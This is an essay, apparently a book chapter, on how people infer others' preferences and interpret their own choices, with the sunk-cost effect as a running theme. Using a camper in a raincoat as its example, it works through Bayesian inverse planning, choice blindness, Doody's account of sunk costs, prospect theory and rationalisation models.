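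Suppose your wife is coming to your office to collect the car keys, but you have to go out and can't tell her where they are. If there is a table by the door, you might leave them there because people usually leave such things there. If you have just moved in and there are only packing cases around the walls, you might leave them in the middle of the carpet because that spot stands out. You would be relying on a shared custom in the first case and on shared reasoning in the second. Hosni and Paris want to understand the reasoning.

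They simplify the problem to choosing one row of noughts and ones from a list, when another person is trying to choose the same row. The other person may see the rows and columns in a different order, so neither can rely on position. One of their lists is:

0001, 0100, 0110, 1111, 0010

They propose three conditions for a sensible method. Rearranging the columns shouldn't affect the choice, and neither should irrelevant information. If a shorter list still contains some of your favourite rows, those should be your favourites on the shorter list too. They prove that only three methods satisfy all the conditions: treating every row as equally good, favouring the rows with the fewest noughts, and favouring the rows with the fewest ones. When a method favours several rows, you pick one at random.

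If both people look for the row with the fewest noughts, they will both choose 1111. If both look for the row with the fewest ones, each will pick one of three tied rows, and they will agree a third of the time. If one looks for the fewest noughts and the other for the fewest ones, they will never agree. So even people who accept all the conditions can fail to match each other's choices.

Hosni and Paris admit that their condition about shorter lists is questionable. On a list where several rows have two ones, 0000 and 1111 seem the obvious choices. But if the list contains only 1100, 0000 and 1111, 1100 would probably stand out to most people. What seems obvious can depend on the alternatives, even when the people choosing are alike.

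Conformity is the right aim when you leave keys for your wife, because you succeed only if she looks where you put them. Someone hiding a loss also needs it, because he has to tell a story that other people will accept. The onlooker at the campsite, however, is trying to be right about the camper. Everyone there could agree that she couldn't possibly love wearing raincoats in the sun and still be wrong.

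## How do people in fact work out what others want?

The other campers will try to work out what the woman in the raincoat wants, whether or not they have a good method. Psychologists have studied how people do this, mostly by showing them a stranger's choices and asking what the stranger wanted. The results show that people take a lot for granted.

### Expected and unexpected choices

In 1965 the psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed that people learn more about someone from an unusual choice than from an expected one. *Inferring Dispositions Using Causal Attribution*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the idea with a woman called Tess. If Tess shakes your hand and says it's nice to meet you, you can't conclude that she is friendly, because unfriendly people do that too. If she sticks out her tongue and walks away, you can be fairly sure she isn't friendly.

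Jones and Davis had tested this with Kenneth Gergen in 1961. Students listened to recordings in which a man applied for a job as a submariner or an astronaut. They learned that submariners had to be sociable and that astronauts had to be happy on their own. When the applicant described himself as the job required, the students were unsure what he was really like, but when a would-be submariner said he liked to keep to himself, they believed him.

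Jones and Davis also thought that people look for what a chosen option has that the rejected options lack. In an example from *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), Alice picks a boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich. If no other box has an aubergine sandwich, she probably likes aubergine. But if hers is also the only box with a cookie, she may have put up with the sandwich to get the cookie.

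Wearing a raincoat in the sun is about as unusual as sticking out one's tongue at a stranger, so on this theory we should learn a lot about the camper from it. But it isn't obvious what we should learn, because she might have unusual tastes, or ordinary tastes and a false belief about the weather, or friends who dared her to do it. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how likely each was to begin with.

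The theory also implies that people should conclude very little from what someone does when she has hardly any choice, yet they often conclude a good deal. In the usual experiment, people read an essay defending a political position and tend to think the writer believes it, even when they know an instructor assigned it. Jones (1979), in *The rocky road from acts to dispositions*, treats this as a mistake. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) argue that it looks like a mistake only if we assume that situations completely determine what people do. Suppose that half of all students support the position, that every supporter would write the essay, and that one opponent in five would refuse. Out of every hundred students, 50 supporters and 40 opponents would write it, so the chance that the writer is a supporter is 50/90, or about 56%, which justifies leaning towards that conclusion but not being certain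 of it.

### Working backwards from a plan

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose a more general account. They think an observer considers what a roughly rational agent would do for each goal she might have, then uses what she did to infer which goals are likely. Like Oesterheld, they use Bayes' theorem, but as a hypothesis about how ordinary people think.

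To work out how likely an agent's actions are given a certain goal, the observer needs a model of how she plans. In the model that Baker and colleagues use, each step before the goal carries a penalty, so the shortest route is best. The agent is noisily rational, meaning that she usually takes that route but sometimes strays from it. The theorem that any behaviour fits any wants doesn't apply once the observer assumes this much rationality.

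We can use the same method when the observer is unsure about someone's beliefs as well as her goals. With some invented numbers, suppose the onlooker thinks that one camper in a thousand loves wearing raincoats in the sun, and that the rest only want to keep dry. On the first afternoon, under a clear sky, he notices a rented raincoat in the camper's bag. An enthusiast would almost certainly have rented one, and three in ten ordinary campers would have done so because the forecast was bad:

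enthusiast: 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

ordinary camper: 0.999 × 0.3 = 0.2997

The chance that she is an enthusiast is 0.0009 / 0.3006, or about 0.3%. It is far more likely that she made a bet on the weather and lost.

The next morning is sunny too, but she crawls out of her tent with the coat on. Dew is dripping from the trees onto the tents, so the onlooker thinks there is a one in ten chance that she woke up believing it was raining:

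| Explanation | Prior | Probability that she would come out in the coat | Prior × probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loves raincoats in the sun | 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.0027 | 3% |
| She wants to keep dry and thinks it is raining | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 96% |
| She wants to keep dry and knows it isn't raining | 0.897 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 1% |

He should conclude that she doesn't know it is dry. A love of raincoats would explain the coat just as well, but it was over thirty times less likely to begin with.

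If she still has the coat on ten minutes later, he should reconsider. Suppose the probability that she would keep it on that long is 0.9 if she loves raincoats, 0.5 if she put it on knowing that it was dry, and only 0.01 if she thought it was raining, because she would have noticed the sun by then. The chance that she loves raincoats rises to 64%, and the chance that she thought it was raining falls to 24%. The 64% is suspiciously high because Bayes' theorem can only compare the explanations someone has thought of, and he has forgotten that she might be trying out a coat before buying one.

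### Aliens in a maze

To test their account, Baker and colleagues told 16 people they would watch intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three places marked A, B and C. Each alien was a dot that moved across a grid with a wall in the middle. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each destination was.

Sometimes the wall had a gap. If the alien went round the wall, people thought the alien was probably not going to B, because the quickest way to B was through the gap. When there was no gap, the same movements didn't make B seem less likely. So people were comparing what the alien did with what it would have done if it had wanted something else.

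In the best model, the alien could change its mind about where it was going. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, but a crude rule that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards did almost as well, at 0.96. The rule failed mainly when the latest moves were ambiguous and only the earlier part of the route showed where the alien was probably going. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the route and then judged where the alien had been heading at an earlier point. The best model scored 0.95, while a model in which the alien never changed its mind scored only 0.57.

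The third experiment was about detours. We could explain any route by supposing that the traveller wanted to visit every point on it, but if a man strays only a little from the shortest way home, we assume that he is just going home. If he goes several blocks out of his way to the same corner, wherever he sets out from, he presumably wants something there. Baker and colleagues showed 23 people up to four routes by the same alien and asked which way it would go from a new starting point. People expected it to repeat a long detour, and grew more confident with each example. A model that allowed for one stop on the way scored 0.96, and the crude rule, adapted to make predictions, scored 0.54. The one-stop model gives a lower prior to a goal with an extra stop, so it adds the stop only when the route would otherwise be very surprising.

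However, the experimenters told participants that the dots had destinations, so participants didn't have to work that out. The dots also didn't want anything, so no guess about their goals could be right or wrong. The experiments therefore show that people reason in much the way the model describes, but not that they are good at finding out what others want.

### Sweets and electric shocks

Jern and colleagues applied the same approach to preferences, and found that it explains why Jones and Davis's principles work. Suppose that Alice values each kind of sweet at either 1 or 2, that the chance of a 2 is 0.4, and that she is more likely to take a bag the more she values what is in it. Before she chooses, our best estimate of how much she values sweet X is 1.40. Her choice raises it by different amounts depending on what she takes and what she turns down:

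takes X and A, turns down B: 1.45

takes X, turns down A: 1.51

takes X, turns down both A and B: 1.56

The estimate rises more when the bag holds nothing else she could have wanted, and when she has given up more to get it. In the model, these principles follow from the assumption that people tend to choose what they value.

In the first experiment, 85 students sorted 47 cards, each showing a choice somebody had made. Half the students saw choices between bags of sweets and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. They ranked highest the choice of a single X over one each of four other sweets. The other students saw choices between sets of electric shocks and judged how well the person could tolerate shock X. The correlation between the model's order and the students' average order was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks.

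The averages hide some differences between people. Jern and colleagues also tried to predict each student's order from simple features of the choices, such as how many shocks the person had accepted. For 21 of the 39 students whose answers about shocks they analysed, a single feature predicted the order better than the researchers' model did. Perhaps people take shortcuts when all the options are bad.

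A second experiment, with 160 people, included a case that Jones and Davis's principles can't settle. Lee takes a bag containing X and A, and turns down a bag of B and C and a bag of D and E. Rachel takes a bag containing only X, and turns down a bag of C and a bag of E. Lee gave up more, which suggests that he likes X more than Rachel does, but Rachel got only X, which suggests the opposite. In 1974 the psychologist Darren Newtson found that people in cases like this think Rachel likes X more, but he couldn't explain why. Jern and colleagues found the same, and their model predicts it. If Rachel values X as highly as possible, none of the other bags can be better for her. Lee could value X just as highly and still prefer one of the other bags, so his choice is weaker evidence that he likes X.

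People don't expect others to choose perfectly, either. In a third experiment, 30 people thought that someone who had picked X several times probably liked it more than someone who had picked it once from the same options. Repeated choices are evidence of a stronger preference only if people don't always choose what they like best.

### Giving in to doughnuts

In the experiments described so far, people only had to allow for occasional random lapses. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) looked at how people explain more systematic lapses. In one example, Alice sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it takes her past a doughnut shop, and she goes in and eats there. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a closer branch. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.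 Perhaps Alice gave in to temptation, and Beth knew she would do the same if she passed the shop.

The model that Evans and colleagues use explains temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*. People value a reward less if they have to wait for it, and the first part of the wait makes the most difference. Suppose we divide each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives:

$100 today = 100, $110 tomorrow = 110 / 2 = 55

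$100 in 30 days = 100 / 31 ≈ 3.2, $110 in 31 days = 110 / 32 ≈ 3.4

Someone who discounts like this will plan to wait for the $110 but take the $100 when the day comes. Similarly, Alice can prefer the café when she sets out but the doughnuts when she can smell them.

Evans and colleagues gave 120 people some background, including two earlier trips on which the walker had gone straight to the café. These people thought the best explanation of Alice's route was that she gave in to temptation, and of Beth's that she was avoiding it. Another 71 people knew nothing about the walker and wrote explanations in their own words. They were more likely to mention preferences and false beliefs. Alice might have liked the second doughnut shop better, or not known that the first was open. This version also had a closed noodle shop on Beth's route, and she might have been heading there without knowing it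 was closed.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone go to the doughnut chain twice and to the café once, by Beth's long route. When asked which the person preferred, 54% said the café. The model gave this answer a probability of 59%. Evans and colleagues count the result as a success, but 27 out of 50 is barely a majority. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that people assume someone prefers whatever they choose most often, since nearly everyone should then have said doughnuts.

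### What infants expect

People expect others to act sensibly long before they can explain why. In the 1990s, the psychologists György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. When the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the barrier. The infants then looked longer if the small circle jumped as before than if it went straight across. Infants usually look longer at things they don't expect, so these infants seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest path, even though they had only seen it jump.

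As Baker and colleagues report, later studies found that infants who know any two of the goal, the action and the surroundings can work out the third. For example, if they see the circle jump but can't see what is in front of it, they expect a barrier. Gergely and his colleagues thought that infants might connect actions directly with goals and obstacles, and learn about minds later, so they didn't conclude that infants understand beliefs and desires. An infant who reasoned this way couldn't explain the raincoat by supposing that the camper thought it was raining.

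Liu and Spelke (2016) found that even six-month-olds expect others to avoid unnecessary effort. According to Liu (2021), people assume that others weigh the effort an action takes against how much they want the result, so they can judge how much someone wants something by how much effort she makes to get it. In a 2017 experiment, Liu and her colleagues found that ten-month-olds do this too.

### Which rock will he keep?

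Children take much longer to learn what adults expect of someone who has already gone to some trouble. Howard and colleagues found that 90 adults expected Pax to keep whichever of his two rocks had been harder to get. They also asked the same adults to imagine Pax as a six-year-old, a baby, a robot or one of several animals. The adults expected the six-year-old to keep that rock too, but not the baby, the raccoon or the chicken. They were more likely to expect this of a character they thought could see actions as wasteful (an average correlation of 0.46) or feel regret (0.44).

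Howard and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether the adults just thought that babies and chickens don't notice effort. They asked some of the 220 people in it which rock Pax would *fetch*. These people thought that babies and chickens were more likely than adults to go for the easy one. So they expected babies and chickens to avoid effort, but not to care about effort they had already made.

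Children aged four to seven don't expect people to honour sunk costs. *The development of the sunk cost bias* (Sehl, 2025) reports a series of studies with 990 children and 934 adults. Adults expected characters in stories to keep whichever object had taken them more effort to get, but five- and six-year-olds chose each object about equally often. The children did take effort into account, because they expected a character who hadn't collected anything yet to choose the easy object. In *Emotions before actions* (2024), children also expected characters to be sadder about an object that had been hard to get.

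Children can use the effort someone has made to predict what he will choose, if they are prompted to think about it. In *Do children predict the sunk cost bias if prompted to consider effort*, Sehl, Denison and Friedman (2024) told 180 children aged five to seven about a boy who climbs into a big hole and a small hole to get a rock from each, and whose mother lets him keep only one. When the experimenter first asked which rock had been harder to get, children of about six and over tended to predict that he would keep that one. When the experimenter instead asked which rock came from the bigger hole, their predictions were random, even though the answer to both questions was the same rock.

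The adults who predicted what a six-year-old Pax would do may have been wrong. Howard and colleagues suggest that the adults assumed children care about waste, when they may not.

### Using oneself as a guide

People often assume that others are like themselves. In 1977 the psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign with a message such as "Eat at Joe's". Those who agreed thought that about 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused thought that only about 33% would. Ross and his colleagues called this the *false consensus effect*. Students also drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who chose differently from them. This fits Jones and Davis's theory that people learn most from unusual choices, but it means that people judge what is unusual partly by what they would do themselves.

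The two groups of students couldn't both be right about the percentage, but both could have been reasonable. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that your own choice is evidence about other people. Suppose you have no idea how many students would wear the sign, and think every proportion from 0% to 100% equally likely. If you then find out that *y* people out of *n* would wear it, you should estimate the chance that the next person would as:

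(*y* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If you know only about yourself, *n* is 1. Your estimate of the share of people who would wear the sign should be 2/3 if you would wear it and 1/3 if you wouldn't, which is very close to what the students said.

Later experiments suggest that people do rely on themselves too much. In 1994 the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement asked people to estimate how many others would agree with various statements from a personality test. Participants who knew how one other person had answered should have given that answer as much weight as their own, but they gave their own more. People who had learned about the false consensus effect beforehand showed it anyway. Jern and colleagues also describe a 2013 study by Orhun and Urminsky, in which voters' own opinions of a candidate affected their estimates of other voters' opinions, even when they knew that those voters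 had voted differently.

Under Dawes's formula, your own choice should matter less as you learn more about other people's. If you know that ten out of twenty other students would wear the sign, you should estimate that 52% of students (12/23) would wear it if you would, and 48% (11/23) if you wouldn't. That is a difference of four percentage points, compared with 33 when you know only your own choice. The formula assumes that you are as likely to be typical as anyone else. A member of the Society for Raincoat Appreciation knows that she isn't typical, so she shouldn't expect strangers to share her taste.

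Our own responses are a better guide to other people's when people don't vary much. Tastes in clothes vary a lot, so the onlooker will learn very little about the camper by asking himself whether he would enjoy wearing a raincoat in the sun. People vary less in what they conclude from what they see and hear. If the onlooker follows the principle of humanity and imagines waking up in her tent, with water pattering on the roof, he will probably realise that he would have put on a raincoat too.

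## How do people interpret their own choices?

People sometimes discover what they like by noticing what they do, and they can give sincere reasons for choices they never made. The camper can presumably tell whether she loves wearing raincoats without working it out from her behaviour, as an onlooker must, but this advantage may be smaller than it seems.

### Reasons for the wrong face

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that when our feelings are weak or unclear, we work out our own attitudes much as an observer would. If someone asks whether you like brown bread, you might reply that you suppose you do, since you're always eating it. Bem called this *self-perception theory*.

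Daryl Bem used his self-perception theory to explain a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. They had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs, then paid them to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. Students who got $1 later said they had enjoyed the tasks more than those who got $20 did. Festinger thought the students felt uncomfortable about lying for so little money, and changed their opinion of the tasks to feel better. Bem thought they could have reached the same opinion without any discomfort. If you hear a man praise a task for $20, you assume he did it for the money, but if he praises it for $1, you assume he means it. When Bem described the experiment to other people, they guessed that the students would answer this way.

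This doesn't show that the students reasoned like observers, because they had turned the pegs themselves. In a 1974 experiment by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper, people wrote an essay against their own views, and they kept those views if they believed a pill was making them tense. So discomfort seems to matter when people act against a clear opinion. Bem's theory is more convincing about brown bread, because few people start with an opinion on it.

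*This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) describes an experiment that the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues reported in 2005. They showed people pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. According to Lumen Learning's *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*, some people had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. It reports that more than 75% of the time, people didn't notice the swap and explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

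This failure to notice is called *choice blindness*, and other researchers have also found it. UCF's *Thinking and Intelligence* describes a replication in which people of Asian descent judged the faces of white women, with similar results. It also describes a survey in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers about political policies, and many people defended the views they had just rejected. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018) swapped the person an eyewitness had picked out of a line-up for someone else. Warnings helped witnesses notice the swap sooner but did not increase the number who noticed it.

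The swaps can also change what people like. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) found that when people judged the same faces again, they gave higher ratings to faces they wrongly believed they had chosen. Bem would expect this, since someone who thinks he chose a face has some evidence that he likes it.

But people may notice swaps without mentioning them. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in people's behaviour and pupil size. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 20% of the answers from people who missed a swap implied that their preferences had changed significantly, while 62% stuck to the original preferences. Someone who says nothing about a swap may be confused or polite, and may still know what he wants.

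These experiments show that a sincere explanation of a choice can be a guess, but not that people never know why they choose things. The preference for one stranger's face over another is often slight, and the camper would surely notice if someone swapped her tent for something obviously different. People's guesses are also ordinary. They mention a smile or a pair of earrings, which an onlooker might have suggested too, so we seem to explain our own choices by the standards we use to interpret other people's.

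### Being easy to read

Doody thinks these standards affect what we choose as well as how we explain it. On his account, the man with the unwanted opera ticket goes to the opera because he can then tell a flattering and believable story in which he hasn't lost out.

Doody argues that social creatures would come to want this because they need teammates who are predictable and usually successful. One objection is that sensible teammates would forgive bad luck. Doody answers that people tend to judge a decision by its result, even when they know exactly how someone made it. The sociologist Erving Goffman reported that casinos sometimes removed or even fired dealers after a long run of bad luck. Doody adds that losing a bet about yourself is especially embarrassing, because if you can't predict what you will feel like doing on Saturday, other people have little hope of predicting it.

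In a passage Doody quotes, the philosopher Victoria McGeer makes the related point that people who are good at understanding others also work to make themselves "readable in accord with those same norms". A man who leaves in the middle of a lecture might look at his watch and wince so that everyone can see he has a train to catch, which gives them a kind of help that astronomers don't get from a planet.

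If McGeer is right, our standards of plausibility are partly self-fulfilling. Campers don't wear raincoats in the sun partly because they know how it would look, and this makes it safer to assume that a camper doesn't want to. But it also makes choices worse evidence of what people would want if nobody were interpreting them. A camper who would like to wear her raincoat in the sun might leave it in her bag to be understood.

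### Changing one's mind

Suppose you pay a nickel to swap your banana for my apple, then pay another nickel to swap back. This looks irrational, but it is hard to say when you went wrong, since you may have wanted each swap when you made it. Some philosophers conclude that rationality includes requirements on how our choices fit together over time. Others, including Brian Hedden, think rationality concerns only what we believe and want at the time of each choice. Doody wants to explain why rationality seems to include requirements over time even if Hedden is right.

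The contestant who put her $50 voucher with the beach holiday and then took the skiing holiday is his main example. When she placed the voucher, she thought there was some chance *p* that she would change her mind. The expected value of each place for the voucher was:

with the beach holiday = (1 − *p*) × 50

with the skiing holiday = *p* × 50

So she was right to put the $50 voucher with the beach holiday if *p* was below one half. If skiing was worth $60 more to her than the beach by the second round, she was also right to give up the voucher to go skiing, although she could have had both if she had put the voucher with skiing.

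Doody thinks she seems foolish because she could have hidden her change of mind. With these numbers, skiing without the voucher is only $10 better for her than the beach with it. If hiding the change of mind is worth more than $10 to her, she makes an ordinary mistake in the second round, and we can criticise her without a special requirement over time. The woman who wanted the ranch holiday makes no such mistake, because everyone can see that she was unlucky.

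We are more forgiving of some changes of mind. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a student must choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. Doody imagines that the student joins the army, finishes his training, and then goes home. He would have done better to stay home from the start, but few people would call him irrational. Doody points out that far more is at stake than a flattering story, that months have passed, and that the student may have become a different sort of person with a different audience to please.

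This is a reasonable account of the student, but the contestant's case has a simpler explanation. She changed her mind within moments, so we suspect she placed the voucher before thinking about what she wanted. We would probably think the same about an alien who didn't care at all what anyone thought of it but wanted a holiday. Doody considers such an alien and suggests that we can't help treating it as one of us. He thinks we call people irrational partly to put pressure on them to be predictable, and that we would put the same pressure on the alien if it lived here. That may be true, but it makes his explanation hard to test, because he can discount our reaction to anyone who lacks the desire he appeals to.

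### Three rival explanations

Psychologists and economists have explained sunk costs in other ways. A good explanation should account for why nobody feels any pressure to wear the raincoat.

Arkes and Blumer thought that people honour sunk costs because they don't want to seem wasteful. Doody objects that wearing the coat should then seem less wasteful than leaving it in the bag. It is also unclear why wasting a ticket is worse than wasting an evening. He thinks the best answer is that an unused ticket is harder to hide than a dull evening. If so, people honour sunk costs to hide their losses, as he claims.

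However, Arkes and Blumer could say that wasting something means failing to get the benefit it is for. A raincoat is for keeping off the rain, and the camper can't get that benefit on a sunny day. The opera-goer can hear the opera. This definition explains the difference between them without referring to an audience. It also explains why nobody burns down a house to avoid wasting the insurance, since insurance is for protection and the owner has already had that.

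Another explanation is that people like to keep to their plans. This doesn't fit the man who bought a ticket just to have the option of going, but perhaps the habit of keeping to plans is so strong that it affects people even when they had no plan. Doody replies that the habit should then affect them in the raincoat case too.

People also sometimes honour sunk costs by *abandoning* a plan. Suppose you buy an old house for $200,000, intending to spend $60,000 on repairs and sell it. Then prices fall, and you can get $170,000 for the house as it is or $240,000 after the repairs:

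sell now: 170,000 − 200,000 = −30,000

repair and sell: 240,000 − 200,000 − 60,000 = −20,000

You should repair the house, and you would if it had been a gift. But the psychologist Chip Heath found that people in such situations are reluctant to spend more once the total cost exceeds the value of the finished project. That reluctance is hard to explain as loyalty to a plan. Doody suggests that selling now makes the loss less obvious, because you can put the money into something else. This seems strained, since selling a house for less than you paid for it is a very obvious loss.

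The last rival is *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, that losses matter more than gains, and that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. To illustrate this, suppose that a gain of *x* feels like √*x* and a loss of *x* feels like −2√*x*. The opera-goer thinks there is an even chance that the evening will be worth 100 more to him than staying at home, and an even chance that it will be worth 110 less. If the ticket was free:

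staying = 0

going = (0.5 × √100) − (0.5 × 2√110) ≈ −5.5

If he paid 100 for it and still feels the loss:

staying = −2√100 = −20

going = (0.5 × 0) − (0.5 × 2√210) ≈ −14.5

A man stays at home if his ticket was free but goes if he paid for it. He is like a gambler who makes one more bet in the hope of breaking even.

Prospect theory can distinguish the opera from the raincoat if going to the opera is a gamble, though Doody doubts it can because the two cases have the same structure. Wearing the coat isn't a gamble. The camper loses 30 if she leaves it in her bag and 35 if she wears it, and on any version of the theory she will prefer to lose 30. Doody has a better objection, which is that people can feel pressure to go to the opera even when they are quite sure they won't enjoy it. According to prospect theory, they then have no more reason to go than the camper has to wear her coat.

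### Other people's money, and mice

As we have seen, people with full-price theatre tickets went to more of the early plays than people with discounted ones. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, point out that the buyers had asked for a season ticket before they heard about the discount, so the people who paid more weren't keener to begin with.

Later results have been mixed. In the Many Labs project, published in 2014, psychologists asked more than 6,000 people to imagine that their favourite football team had an important game on a freezing day. People were slightly more likely to say they would go if they imagined having paid for the ticket. Eyster and colleagues list studies that found sunk-cost effects in business, professional sport and auctions, and four that found none. In one of the four, Nava Ashraf and colleagues sold a water purifier to households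 in Zambia at different prices, and the households that paid more were no more likely to use it.

Some of the evidence fits Doody's hypothesis well. If people are hiding their own losses, they should care most about costs they chose to incur. In a laboratory experiment that Eyster and colleagues describe, sunk costs had a much larger effect on people who were responsible for the original investment. They also describe a study of companies that had bought other companies, in which buyers became less willing to sell when the cost of a purchase rose after the decision. This effect was much weaker if the chief executive who made the purchase had left. Doody adds that people honour sunk costs less when everyone can see that carrying on would be worse than never having started. He admits that his rivals could explain many of these results too.

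A 2018 finding by the psychologist Christopher Olivola is harder for Doody to explain. In eight experiments with about 6,000 people, Olivola found that people also honour costs that *somebody else* has paid. For example, someone might feel that she ought to use a ticket because a friend spent a lot of money on it. She made no choice that turned out badly, so she has no loss of her own to hide. The effect was no weaker when the other person was a stranger or would never find out what she did, which counts against the reply Doody could make, that she is protecting her friend's story or feelings.

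So hiding one's own losses can't be the whole explanation. A dislike of waste fits Olivola's results better, since a ticket goes to waste no matter who bought it. But it doesn't explain why responsibility matters so much in the other studies, and people may well have both motives.

Doody also wrote in 2020 that there were no clear cases of animals honouring sunk costs, which is what we should expect if the motive for honouring them is to tell a good story. But Brian Sweis, David Redish and their colleagues had reported in 2018 that mice and rats do something very similar. The animals heard a tone that indicated how long they would have to wait for food, and they could give up at any time. With the same time left to wait, they were less likely to give up if they had already waited longer. People waiting to watch short videos did the same.

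Mice presumably don't care about their life stories. However, the result may have nothing to do with sunk costs, as Torben Ott, Adam Kepecs and their colleagues argued in 2022. Suppose that half of all mice are hungry and never give up, and that every ten seconds, half of the other mice still waiting give up. Then 25% of mice starting a ten-second wait will give up. Of 100 mice starting a twenty-second wait, 75 are left after ten seconds, and only 25 of those aren't hungry. Half of those 25 will give up in the last ten seconds, which is 17% of the 75. The mice that have waited longer are more persistent only because many of the less persistent ones have left.

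Even if mice do honour sunk costs, people could have an extra reason to do so. But Doody can no longer use the animals as evidence for his view.

### What can people tell themselves?

Doody's account needs some limit on the stories people can tell, because otherwise the camper could convince herself that she loves raincoats. Economists have built two mathematical models with such limits.

In *Rationalization*, Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013) imagine a woman called Dee, who picks whatever she likes best from the options she can justify to herself. They use "rationalise" to mean making excuses. Dee has *rationales*, stories in which some options are better than others. She can justify an option if at least one of her rationales puts it above everything else on the menu.

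Suppose that Dee would rather see a film than work, and would rather work than visit a relative in hospital. She has two rationales. According to one, her work is urgent and comes before everything else. According to the other, it isn't urgent, and visiting the hospital is best, seeing the film is second best, and working is worst. If she can only work or see the film, she tells herself that her work can wait, and sees the film. If she could also visit the hospital, neither rationale puts the film first, so she works, which she prefers to visiting the hospital. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, although her preferences never change.

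The model would be empty if it could fit any choices. But it does rule some out, because an option that Dee can justify on a long menu is one she can also justify on a shorter menu. If a story says that something is better than five alternatives, it also says that it is better than any two of them. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that someone's choices fit the basic version of the model if and only if they satisfy this condition:

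*Weak WARP* is the condition that if someone chooses x when the only options are x and y, and also chooses x from a longer menu that includes y, then she doesn't choose y from any part of that menu that includes both x and y.

Suppose Dee sees a film when her only alternative is work, works when she could also visit the hospital, and sees the film when she could do any of these or go to the gym. She can justify the film when all four options are available, so she could also have justified it when the gym wasn't an option. She worked instead, so she must prefer work to the film. But she could also have justified working when the film was the only alternative, and she saw the film, so she must prefer the film to work. She can't prefer each to the other, so no preference between them can explain all three choices.

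The model can give a wrong interpretation when people's scruples don't fit its assumptions. Cherepanov and colleagues mention Amartya Sen's example of someone who feels awkward about taking the most comfortable chair. With three chairs she takes the second most comfortable, and with only the second- and third-best available she takes the third-best. The model can fit these choices only if she prefers the third-best chair to the second-best, because it assumes that if she could justify taking the second-best chair when there was a better one, she could still justify it when there wasn't.

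Eyster and colleagues start with people who have already chosen something and regret it. In their model, a person makes a choice, learns something about the world, and then makes another choice. At that point, she picks both an action and a rationale, which in this model is a utility function, to make this as large as possible:

(1 − γ) × *u* + γ × (*v* − *v*\*)

Here *u* is how good her two choices are by her real preferences, and *v* is how good they are according to the rationale. *v*\* is the best she could have done according to the rationale if she had known how things would turn out. So *v* − *v*\* is zero if the rationale makes her choices look perfect, and negative if it leaves something to regret. γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about justifying herself.

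They apply this to Thaler's snowstorm, using a man called Bob who paid $100 for a basketball ticket. The game is really worth 180 to him, and driving through the snow costs him 200. If he stays at home, he has lost 100, and no rationale can hide it, because he would have been better off at home without a ticket. His total is −100. If he goes, his real result is:

180 − 200 − 100 = −120

But he can tell himself that the game is worth 300 or more, in which case he was right to buy the ticket and is right to use it. He then has nothing to regret, and his total is −120 × (1 − γ), which is better than −100 whenever γ is above 1/6. If the ticket had been free, he would have stayed home, because he would have had nothing to regret there.

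Eyster and colleagues then turn the ticket into a financial investment. Bob pays $100 for the right to make a deal that will earn him $180 in good weather and lose him $20 in snow. When it snows, nobody expects him to go through with the deal, although the numbers are the same as before. Under every believable rationale, Bob prefers more money to less, so he can't tell himself that he wanted to lose another $20.

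We can do the same sums for the camper, who paid 30 for her coat and would lose another 5 by wearing it in the sun. Suppose she can't convince herself that wearing it is worth more than 0. Her totals are:

leaving it in the bag = −30

wearing it = −35 × (1 − γ) − 30γ = −35 + 5γ

Wearing the coat is worse for any γ below 1. But if she is camping with the Society for Raincoat Appreciation, she might be able to convince herself that wearing it is worth 40. She would then have nothing to regret, her total would be −35 × (1 − γ), and she would wear the coat if γ were above 1/7.

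The model's predictions depend on which rationales we allow. If we allowed all of them, Bob could stay at home and tell himself that he doesn't care what happens to him. He would then feel no regret and give up nothing, and the model would predict that nobody ever honours a sunk cost. Eyster and colleagues therefore allow only preferences that a person could believably have. Bob can convince himself that he loves basketball, but not that he would get $100 of pleasure from eating the ticket.

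As a rule of thumb, they suggest allowing a preference if some people like Bob would act on it with full information. For example, some fans would pay $100 for a game even if they knew it was going to snow. This test is more definite than asking what is "natural to care about", but we still have to decide which people are like Bob and how many of them would have to act on the preference. They also prove that, with enough data about someone's choices between menus of lotteries, we could work out both her real preferences and her rationales without assuming either. That would take far more data than anyone has about a camper, and it works only if the model correctly describes how she chooses.

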